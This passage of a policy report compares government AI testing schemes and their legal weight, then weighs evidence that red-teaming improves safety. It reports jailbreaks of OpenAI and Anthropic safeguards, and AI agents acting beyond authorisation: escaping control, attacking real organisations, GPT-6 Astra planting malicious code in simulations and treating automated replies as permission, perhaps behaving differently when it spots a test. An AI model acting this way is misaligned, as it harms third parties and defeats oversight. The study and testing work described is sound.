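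| Access | No published terms for companies | A working application, for up to three months | The model, or a set of unpublished data |
| Disclosure | Results published unless the company refuses | A public case study, without the results | Scores on a public leaderboard, with the model's name |

NIST asks for the most openness and Singapore for the least. A start-up with an excellent model would probably choose the public leaderboard, since a good score there is free advertising, while one with a mediocre model would gain more from private criticism.

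Under Korea's disclosure policy, which dates from June 2026, companies can refuse publication of their results, and the institute may leave out a model's name at the company's request. Both rules make it easier for companies to agree to a test. But companies with poor results are the most likely to refuse publication, so the published results will tend to look better than the average. A foreign buyer who knows about the rules will wonder about the companies whose results are missing. An institute that wants its results to help exporters therefore has to be willing to publish some unfavorable ones.

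### Whether free public testing drives out private testers

Governments that offer free testing may take customers from the firms that sell it. If those firms close, or new ones never open, companies could end up with fewer testers than before and have to queue at a public institute that can't serve them all. Economists call this crowding out. The risk is greatest when the public service does the same job as the private one and has enough capacity to replace it.

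Neither condition currently holds for these schemes. Singapore's agency finds customers for private testers, who do the testing themselves. The Korean institute mostly examines models for dangerous abilities, which few hospitals or banks would pay a private firm to do. NIST comes closest to competing with private business, because some companies also keep hidden questions and sell the results. However, it is starting with three rather specialised tasks.

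Supporters reply that public schemes create demand for private testers. They argue that a buyer who can't tell a careful tester from a careless one will tend to choose the cheaper one or do without, so good testers struggle to charge enough to cover their costs. Singapore's government accepts this diagnosis. Technical testing services "remain in short supply", according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), and businesses have trouble identifying capable firms because nobody has clearly defined what a qualified one is.

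The AI Verify Foundation addresses this by accrediting testers. It assesses their technical skill, track record, finances and capacity at no charge. Accreditation lasts 12 months and covers only the kinds of testing a firm has shown it can do. The first five firms, announced on 14 October 2026, were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). This gives the clinic's supplier a much shorter list to choose from. Accreditation doesn't prove that a product is safe, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* page. A test covers agreed risks on a particular date and doesn't cover later changes to the product.

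AIDX, one such firm, sells a testing platform that draws on about 10,000 test cases in areas such as threatening content, cultural bias and personal data. The platform rates each result from 1 to 5 (정, 2026, *AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'…AIDX가 키우는 싱가포르 제3자 검증 생태계*). A small company could not easily assemble a collection like that for a single product.

Some signs suggest that demand is growing. Ng Cher Pong, the head of Singapore's digital agency, urged more firms to seek accreditation as companies ask for more independent assessments, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). But Ng runs one of the organisations behind the schemes, and demand might have grown without them. In the same speech he described several recent incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, and these probably did more than any government programme to make companies want assessments.

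The schemes may also harm testers in less obvious ways. The sandbox overview mentions testers who worked for free in earlier rounds and might now want to be paid. Free work is a normal way to win customers in a new market, but a company that got its first test for nothing may resist paying full price for the next. Small testing firms can't afford to work unpaid for as long as PwC can.

Accreditation could favour firms that already know the organisers. Four of the five accredited firms had carried out nine of the 13 tests in the sandbox's latest group. The foundation may simply have chosen experienced testers, as it should. But it also looks for a track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore, and a good new firm from abroad may have neither. If buyers start to insist on accreditation, such a firm could lose customers to accredited rivals, even though the government never offered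 a free test.

The objection is weak against the current schemes, and the reply is plausible but unproven. The objection could become stronger if Korea's institute began to supply testing staff as well as machines at its shared facility. Finding out whether Singapore has created lasting demand would require checking how many companies paid for another test after their next big product change. The foundation's counts of applications, sectors and countries don't measure this.

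## Whether testing should be voluntary, and what a test counts for in law

Almost every service described so far is voluntary. The bank can choose whether to download Inspect, and OpenAI can choose whether to give CAISI access to a model. Some people think the law should require developers to submit to testing, while others think compulsion would make the tests worse.

Developers also want to know how they can use a good result. It might prove compliance, meaning that the authorities must treat the company as having obeyed the law. It might only be evidence, which an official or a court can weigh along with everything else, or it might have no legal effect.

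### Arguments for and against a legal duty

The main argument for voluntary testing is that companies share more with testers who can't penalize them. Anthropic gave CAISI documents on its models' known weaknesses. A company would be more reluctant to give such documents to a body that could fine it or block its product. Its lawyers would probably hand over only what the law required, and the testers would spend weeks looking for faults the developer already knew about.

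Supporters of voluntary testing also point out that testing rules go out of date quickly. In about a year, the British institute's expert-level hacking exercises went from too hard for any model to fairly easy for Mythos. If Parliament had written those exercises into law in early 2025, the legal test would already be a poor way to distinguish between the strongest models.

The argument against voluntary testing is that a company can decline a test, delay it, or ignore the result. The companies with the most to hide have the most reason to decline. A developer that waits a month for its results may also lose customers to a rival that launches at once, and a legal duty would make the rival wait too. After several AI agents had escaped their developers' control, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said that voluntary reports from companies "have proven insufficient". Arnold was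 calling for compulsory reporting of incidents, but the same complaint applies to voluntary testing, because in both cases the company decides what outsiders learn.

The worry that rules will become outdated is easier to answer, because a legislature can require testing and leave the choice of tests to an agency or standards body, which can update them every few months. The worry about candour is harder to dismiss, and there is little evidence either way. Candour probably depends on who receives the results, so a law could, for example, make one body responsible for testing and another for penalties, and limit what the first may tell the second.

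A legal duty to test can also be weaker than it sounds. One proposal would have made CAISI's evaluations compulsory before release, but CAISI would have had no power to block a model, and developers could have launched without a completed test if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, concluded that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

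### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of the order is about defending government computers, but one section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a testing scheme for frontier models.

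The scheme starts with classified benchmark tests of what a model can do in cyberattacks. Officials choose a threshold, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the president's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency. The threshold is also classified, and officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

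Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and the tests themselves might give attackers ideas. But a developer can't easily plan a launch without knowing whether its model will be covered, and outsiders can't check that the NSA treats rival companies alike. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, because these centres don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

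A developer with a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that the government helps to choose and that receive the model early to strengthen their defences. The 30-day limit was a compromise between the 90 days allowed in a May draft and the 14 that some in the industry wanted, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

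The order also states explicitly that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, permit or advance clearance for developing or releasing a model. A developer can therefore refuse to take part without breaking any rule. In the law firm Skadden's guide *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues found no penalty for refusing, but warned that a company that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner.

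### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was ready by the August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official gave no details of the measurements the government would use or how it would report the results, according to Reuters's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The text was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). By then federal agencies also faced a lawsuit over the secrecy, reported in September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

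Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that keeps detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean that a developer's staff might lose some access to their own model. That would be a significant restriction, since companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

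Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This should make the results more useful, because the British institute's two tests of Mythos Preview gave quite different results for an early version and a later one.

The framework leaves out open-weight models. Their developers avoid a possible delay, but some of them told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. The framework also therefore doesn't cover the Chinese models that worry US officials, although CAISI can download and test those without permission.

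### How voluntary the American scheme is

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the decision partly to a disagreement over a possible flaw in the model's safeguards. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a general launch in July. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public.

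The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. The centre is a left-leaning critic of the administration, but some conservatives and libertarians agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, including the administration, seems to know what a company must do to get a powerful model approved. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Nolan that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime".

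The export controls did not technically break the promise in the order. The promise covers only what that section of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department used a separate power. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, a developer that saw what happened to Anthropic is unlikely to treat the next request as optional.

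Developers in the United States therefore face some of the pressure of compulsory testing without the published criteria that a good law would provide. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system by order without authority from Congress.

A good result in the secret tests has no formal legal value for the developer. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer couldn't rely on it to challenge a later restriction. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities before the launch and still received a request to hold the model back.

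State law can give companies more protection. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, which explicitly includes red-teaming. The company can do that testing itself with free tools and doesn't need a government expert.

### What Congress might require

Members of Congress have proposed several kinds of duty. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make government testing, run by the Department of Energy, compulsory for developers whose models exceed a set amount of computing power. Developers could not sell such a model without taking part, and would face steep daily fines for breaking the rules, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

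The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, relies more on private checks. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would need a competent outsider to certify that they were following their chosen safety frameworks. The very largest would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety practices were good enough, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

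The voluntary agreements most obviously lack this last power. Under the FRONTIER Act, though, the government would not necessarily test anything itself, and the quality of the checks would depend on the private verifiers. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Peters presented the bill as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork". State laws do differ. Of three state laws that DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compares, only Illinois's requires third-party audits.

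If Congress chooses compulsory government tests, the order may have made its work easier. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a compulsory scheme would need a reliable way to tell when a model has become dangerous, and the agencies now have instructions to build one.

### Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to domestic companies and to foreign companies with Korean users, and it sets safety duties for two kinds of system.

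"High-impact" AI is AI used in fields such as health care, energy and hiring, where it can significantly affect people's lives or rights. Companies that provide it must manage its risks, arrange human supervision and keep records. "High-performance" AI means the largest models. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life and report to the science ministry on what they have done, according to the law firm Cooley.

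The main criterion for a high-performance model is that its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. This is a total and not a speed. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. A model with a trillion parameters would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Only a few of the world's largest models are likely to qualify, and a typical Korean start-up's model would fall far below the threshold. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, also lists state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights as criteria.

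A fixed threshold like this can become outdated. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a model as dangerous as today's largest may eventually fall below the threshold.

The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $21,000. Cooley's list of finable offences includes failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative when one is required, refusing an inspection and disobeying a corrective order. It doesn't include failing to assess a large model's risks. Apparently the ministry could fine a company for that only if the company disobeyed an order to correct it. But the ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, which a large company would fear much more than a fine.

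For at least the first year, the ministry is generally not imposing fines or opening investigations, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. The duties already apply, so a company that ignores them is breaking the law even if it isn't fined.

Industry wanted the delay. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups surveyed in December 2025 did not feel ready to comply. Lee would prefer phased enforcement with higher penalties. She also reports the criticism that the Act requires companies to produce a lot of documents about their procedures but does little to ensure that the resulting systems are safe.

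A test by Korea's AI Safety Institute does not prove that a company has complied with the Act. Under the Act, the institute evaluates risks and develops standards, while the ministry enforces the duties. A developer can use the institute's findings as evidence when it reports to the ministry. Certification has a little more legal effect. Article 30 directs providers of high-impact AI to make an effort to have it verified or certified in advance, and directs public bodies to give priority to certified products when they use such AI. A certificate could therefore help the clinic's supplier sell its booking assistant to a public hospital. If the supplier doesn't know whether the assistant counts as high-impact, it can ask the ministry to decide.

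### The European Union's power to test

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to evaluate their models, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold.

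The companies can do this testing themselves or hire someone else to do it. They can follow a code of practice to show that they are meeting their duties. The code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify how much access that is, so two companies could reasonably give outsiders very different amounts of time and information.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, either to check whether a company has complied when its documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to examine it. If it finds a breach, it can restrict the model's sale or fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

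These evaluations are more like tax inspections than like the British institute's tests. A developer can't book one as a free service, and will prepare for it as it would for an inspection. If compulsion does make companies less candid, the effect should be easier to see here than anywhere else.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's other main duties, which cover "high-risk" systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The bank's chatbot is probably not high-risk while it only answers questions about fees, but it would be if the bank used it to decide who can borrow.

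### Sandboxes and testing facilities

A company preparing for the high-risk rules can apply to a regulatory sandbox, where it develops and tests a product under a regulator's supervision. The Act requires every member state to have a sandbox or share one with other countries, and small companies can generally use it for free.

Of the arrangements described here, the sandbox gives a test the clearest legal value. When a company finishes, the regulator writes an exit report on what the company did and learned. The company can use the report to help show that it has complied, and Article 57 requires the officials and approved private bodies that check products to take the report "positively into account". If the company followed the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, it can't be fined under the Act for mistakes it made in the sandbox, but it still has to compensate anyone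 it harms.

An exit report is therefore strong evidence but not proof. The company must still go through the normal check before it sells the product, and the inspectors can disagree with the sandbox's findings.

EU-funded public testing facilities have a more modest role, giving companies equipment, realistic conditions and technical advice. A company can include a facility's results in the documents it must keep about a high-risk product, but inspectors don't have to give those results special weight. The same is true of a report from Inspect or Project Moonshot. An inspector would probably trust the facility's report more, because someone other than the developer was involved.

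### Whether the Act covers testing itself

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development done before a model goes on the market, because lawmakers wanted to keep regulators out of laboratories. This exemption became controversial in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests.

The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the exemption means the law doesn't cover such tests, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Commission apparently still considers the matter open, since it was planning formal investigations of both companies, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg story on 4 December.

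The text partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. A developer could argue that it meant to test only inside the simulation and that the agent got out by accident. That argument would be weaker if the developer had deliberately connected the agent to the internet. The exemption also covers only the period before release, so it shouldn't protect tests on a model that is already on sale.

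If the lawyers who favour a broad exemption are right, the odd result could be that a developer has a legal duty to red-team its model but no duty under the Act to do it safely before release. Other laws, including those against computer intrusion, would still apply.

### Britain's decision to wait

Britain has no law that requires AI developers to submit to testing. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks.

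This makes some sense for a country whose testers depend on American companies. If Britain alone made testing compulsory, a developer could delay its British launch or stop sharing more than the law required. Companies would find it harder to avoid a duty that most large economies had adopted. But agreements of this kind are often not binding, and the British institute could spend years waiting for powers that Parliament could give it much sooner.

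Until then, a test by the British institute has no special legal status, though it can be evidence under other laws. Levi and colleagues note that British and European data protection authorities may expect a company to consult them if it finds that a high risk to individuals remains. The bank could use its own Inspect results to help judge whether its chatbot poses such a risk.

| Place | Duty to test | Legal weight of a government test or a free tool's report |
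|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal duty | None under the June order; a company's own red-teaming can support a defence in Texas |
| South Korea | Risk assessment for the largest models; fines mostly suspended for at least a year | Evidence; certification also helps in selling to public bodies |
| European Union | Adversarial testing for the most powerful general-purpose models | Officials must give weight to a sandbox's exit report; other reports are ordinary evidence |
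| Britain | No duty specific to AI | Evidence under other laws, such as data protection |

### How standards connect tests to the law

Laws like the AI Act require "adversarial testing" without explaining how to do it. Technical standards can set out the steps that experts agree a proper test should follow. A regulator or a foreign customer can then judge a report by whether the tester followed them.

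The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner for electrical standards, the IEC, are developing a series of AI testing standards, ISO/IEC 42119. They published its general part, 42119-2, on 3 November 2025. It adapts existing methods for testing software and adds others needed for AI. Testers check the quality of the training data, then the trained model. They look for bias, try inputs designed to deceive the system, and watch for "drift", a gradual loss of performance after launch. They first work out which risks are greatest, then decide how much effort to put into each test.

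The part on red-teaming, 42119-7, is still in development. Work began in March 2025, and the target completion date is December 2027, according to ETRI, the Korean research institute that houses the country's AI Safety Institute. An ETRI researcher is the editor. The first of the EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems also begin in December 2027, so companies will have to plan their tests before the standard is ready.

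ETRI says the general standard provides testing methods that the Korean and European laws require for high-impact and high-risk systems. ETRI led the work on the standard, so this claim is partly advertising, and it could mislead companies about the standard's legal effect. Under the AI Act, a company gets a "presumption of conformity" if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one that European standards bodies have adopted at the Commission's request and the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. Inspectors must then assume that the company has met the requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. An ISO document doesn't create this presumption by itself.

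Singapore has taken a simpler approach, with tables called crosswalks that match its AI Verify framework to documents from other countries and international bodies. One covers NIST's guide to managing AI risks, and another covers ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company that has completed a check in AI Verify can look up which part of the other document that check helps to satisfy.

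For the Korean firm selling its booking assistant abroad, a crosswalk could save a lot of repeated paperwork. It can also show which requirements have no matching check and need separate work. But even with a crosswalk, a Singaporean report doesn't count as a certificate. To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the firm would need an independent auditor, who would examine how the firm manages AI but wouldn't necessarily test whether the assistant reveals a patient's appointments.

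## Whether government red-teaming leads to safer products

A company can meet every legal duty to test without changing its product. Testing makes a product safer only if the testers find a fault the developer would have missed, the developer fixes it, and the fix holds when someone else later attacks the product. There is good public evidence that government testers find faults and fair evidence that developers fix them, but the evidence on whether the fixes hold is poor.

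### The 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic

The most detailed accounts date from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described how CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had attacked their products.

CAISI's team studied ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and uses software for a customer. The team used early access to learn the product's design, and attacked the version that OpenAI later released. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two previously unknown security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the customer on other websites.

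CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

This is probably the best single piece of evidence that a government test changed a product. OpenAI named the product, described the danger and said how long the fix took. A less persistent team would have dismissed the flaws. But customers were already using the product when CAISI attacked it, and OpenAI didn't say whether its own staff would have found the flaws a week later, or whether CAISI attacked again after the fix. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributed the early misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, which makes the government's contribution look larger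 than in OpenAI's own account.

AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, testing the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May to August 2025. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations, and switched off selected protections so the testers could attack one part of the system at a time.

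AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described faults in the product's settings that let harmful material through unchecked. Others described universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests it should refuse. OpenAI responded by fixing software, changing how it enforced its rules, and training its filters further. It did not say how long these changes took.

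The number of reports somewhat overstates the danger that OpenAI removed, because an ordinary attacker would have had much more trouble finding some of the faults. AISI had inside information, and OpenAI had turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

Anthropic asked US CAISI and UK AISI to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that look for attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. They tested several versions, some before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the testers received, including models with no, partial and full protection, and documents on how the safeguards were designed. The testers could also see the filters' scores as they worked, so they could judge how close each attempt came to getting through.

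Government red-teamers found ways to mislead Anthropic's filters and to disguise harmful requests. Anthropic patched the first kind of weakness and improved its filters to recognise more disguises. One universal jailbreak exposed a weakness in the whole design, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards rather than block only that attack. This was probably the most valuable change in either company's account, because a redesign can stop a family of attacks. Anthropic did not say how long its fixes took, and it was still working on its response to a more recent jailbreak when it published its account.

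Nearly all these details come from the companies, which like to appear cooperative. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the testers had deep access but leaves the other details to the companies' posts. CAISI credited its research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the same two posts. The government statements therefore add little independent evidence. But a company has no obvious reason to invent faults in its own products, and the institutes could have objected to a false account, so it is reasonable to believe that the faults were real and that the companies acted on them.

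It is harder to tell whether customers became safer. OpenAI says AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end, anyone developing a new universal jailbreak would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account before they finished. This claim matters most for the public, but OpenAI published no figures to support it.

Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency built a filter for nuclear misuse, which Anthropic runs on real conversations with Claude. Anthropic said that early data suggested the filter was working well. That claim is vague, and the project was more joint design than red-teaming, but it provides some evidence from real use, which the other cases lack.

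### From ten minutes to seven hours

Case reports can't show whether safeguards are improving in general. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides the best-known evidence on that by comparing two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get past the older system's safeguards against biological misuse, using an attack that was already public. The newer system took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI has nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and these attacks extract answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

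A safeguard that takes AISI's experts seven hours to break is useful, because AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, and the company might notice and ban the novice in the meantime. But a skilled and determined group could break it in a working day.

The comparison also covers only two systems and one kind of misuse, so it does not show a general trend. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that the progress is "not universal". In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, said that bypassing one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Two systems could therefore differ tenfold just because they came from different companies, even if safeguards had not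 improved over time.

Luck matters too, because testers may stumble on a working attack early or late. Suppose that they are equally likely to succeed in any given minute. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the newer one takes at least *r* times as long as the older one is

1 / (1 + *r*).

Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, so the chance is 1 in 43, or about 2.3%. Luck alone is an unlikely explanation, at least if AISI did not pick the pair because the gap was so large. On the same assumption, though, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. The newer system was probably harder to break, but two measurements are too few to tell how much harder.

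Even if the gain was real and large, government testing may not have caused it. AISI itself attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into developing, testing and deploying them. It also used attacks from a public contest, which it ran with the testing firm Gray Swan, to check whether more capable models are harder to trick. General ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted the attacks (R² = 0.097), which leaves company effort as the most likely explanation.

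Government testing is one part of developers' safety testing, and perhaps a small one. OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards included three campaigns totalling more than 5,000 hours, and the company also used several other outside testers. Anthropic runs public programmes that reward people for reporting faults. Neither company has published how many faults only the government testers found.

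The companies that give testers the most access may already spend the most on safety. Their products would then be safer than others even if the tests achieved nothing. AISI also concentrates on the leading systems, so few similar systems are left untested for comparison.

The measure is also a problem, because AISI's experts time their own attacks. After OpenAI used a set of AISI's jailbreaks to improve its monitoring, AISI had to find new ones. A system can become much harder for AISI's experts to break while staying just as easy for an attacker with different methods. On the other hand, Davies said that his team had developed more sophisticated attacks every time the defenders made progress, so seven hours may understate how much the safeguards improved. Hours of expert work may soon be a poor measure in any case, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces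 universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Safeguards improved most against biological misuse, where AISI worked most closely with OpenAI, and remained weak in many other areas. This pattern suggests that government testing helped, but the companies also concentrated their own spending on biological misuse because the potential harm was so great. The improvement could therefore be due to the government, the companies or both.

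### GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks

A 2026 test reflects less well on how developers respond. It followed the accident that July in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It then built a simulation to test whether OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, would act similarly.

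AISI asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity test. Other AI models simulated everything that Astra could reach, so it couldn't harm anyone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers also switched off OpenAI's cyber filters.

According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. The targets were simulated open-source projects unrelated to its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first, but it sometimes treated an automated reply as a yes.

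OpenAI knew about the behaviour before the launch. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model on 3 September, included early results from AISI, which showed attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%). AISI's full report, with the higher figure, followed on 28 September. Both sets of tests took place before the release, so the difference doesn't mean that the model got worse.

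In the card's section on AISI's tests, OpenAI described the findings and the limits of the method but no fix. The card's list of revisions runs to 29 September, the day after AISI's full report, and includes no reply to the report. OpenAI may have acted privately or answered elsewhere. It had responded to the July accident by publishing its own account of what GPT-5.6 Sol had done.

Astra did go on sale with a new protection that might stop such attacks. OpenAI now monitors the model's reasoning and actions whenever a customer lets it use tools, and can step in if it detects serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI said this system grew out of its experience of running Astra internally. Because AISI's test came before the monitoring, a reader could easily credit the government with a change the company was already making.

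AISI's result also conflicts with OpenAI's main message about the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, said Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but didn't mention that AISI had found the opposite. OpenAI did have evidence for its claim from one of its tests, in which it placed tempting targets outside a very difficult assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did.

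Both results may be correct, since the scenarios differed. Astra may also have behaved differently in AISI's test because it recognised the simulation. But a customer who read only the overview would have thought the question settled. Here the government's test was useful as a second opinion, even though it led to no public fix.

It also produced a remedy that customers can apply themselves. AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack and told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, a drop of 44 percentage points, give or take about 16. AISI kept the model and scenarios the same, so the new instructions fairly clearly caused the drop. Very little of the other evidence on this subject is as clear. A bank that builds an agent on Astra could rewrite its instructions the same day without waiting for OpenAI,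 although an attack in 4 of 49 runs is still far too many for an agent that can move money.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, measured how well the two models could break into a carefully secured company network when asked to, with their safeguards off. It doesn't show whether the newer model still attacks outsiders without being asked. AISI would have to repeat the September simulations on that model to find out.

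### Public red-teaming contests

A government team has a few dozen experts at most, and they may all think alike. Public contests bring in many more people. In August 2023, with the White House's support, more than 2,000 visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas tried to get unwanted outputs from eight language models. Developers have long since replaced those models. Singapore's nine-country challenge was narrower, covering only multilingual and multicultural bias.

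Events like these can reveal failures that a developer's own staff hadn't thought of, but someone has to check afterward to find out whether the developer fixed them.

Red-teaming exercises also produce alarming headlines. In a contest that CAISI worked on, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to defeat AI models, and every model failed at least once. With so many attempts, even a very robust model will probably fail at least once. If contestants attack a model 20,000 times, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%.

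The contest therefore shows that no model was perfect, which few people had doubted. A developer would learn more from the success rate and the skill the successful attacks required. But a single success can still be serious if the winner's method works for everyone who copies it.

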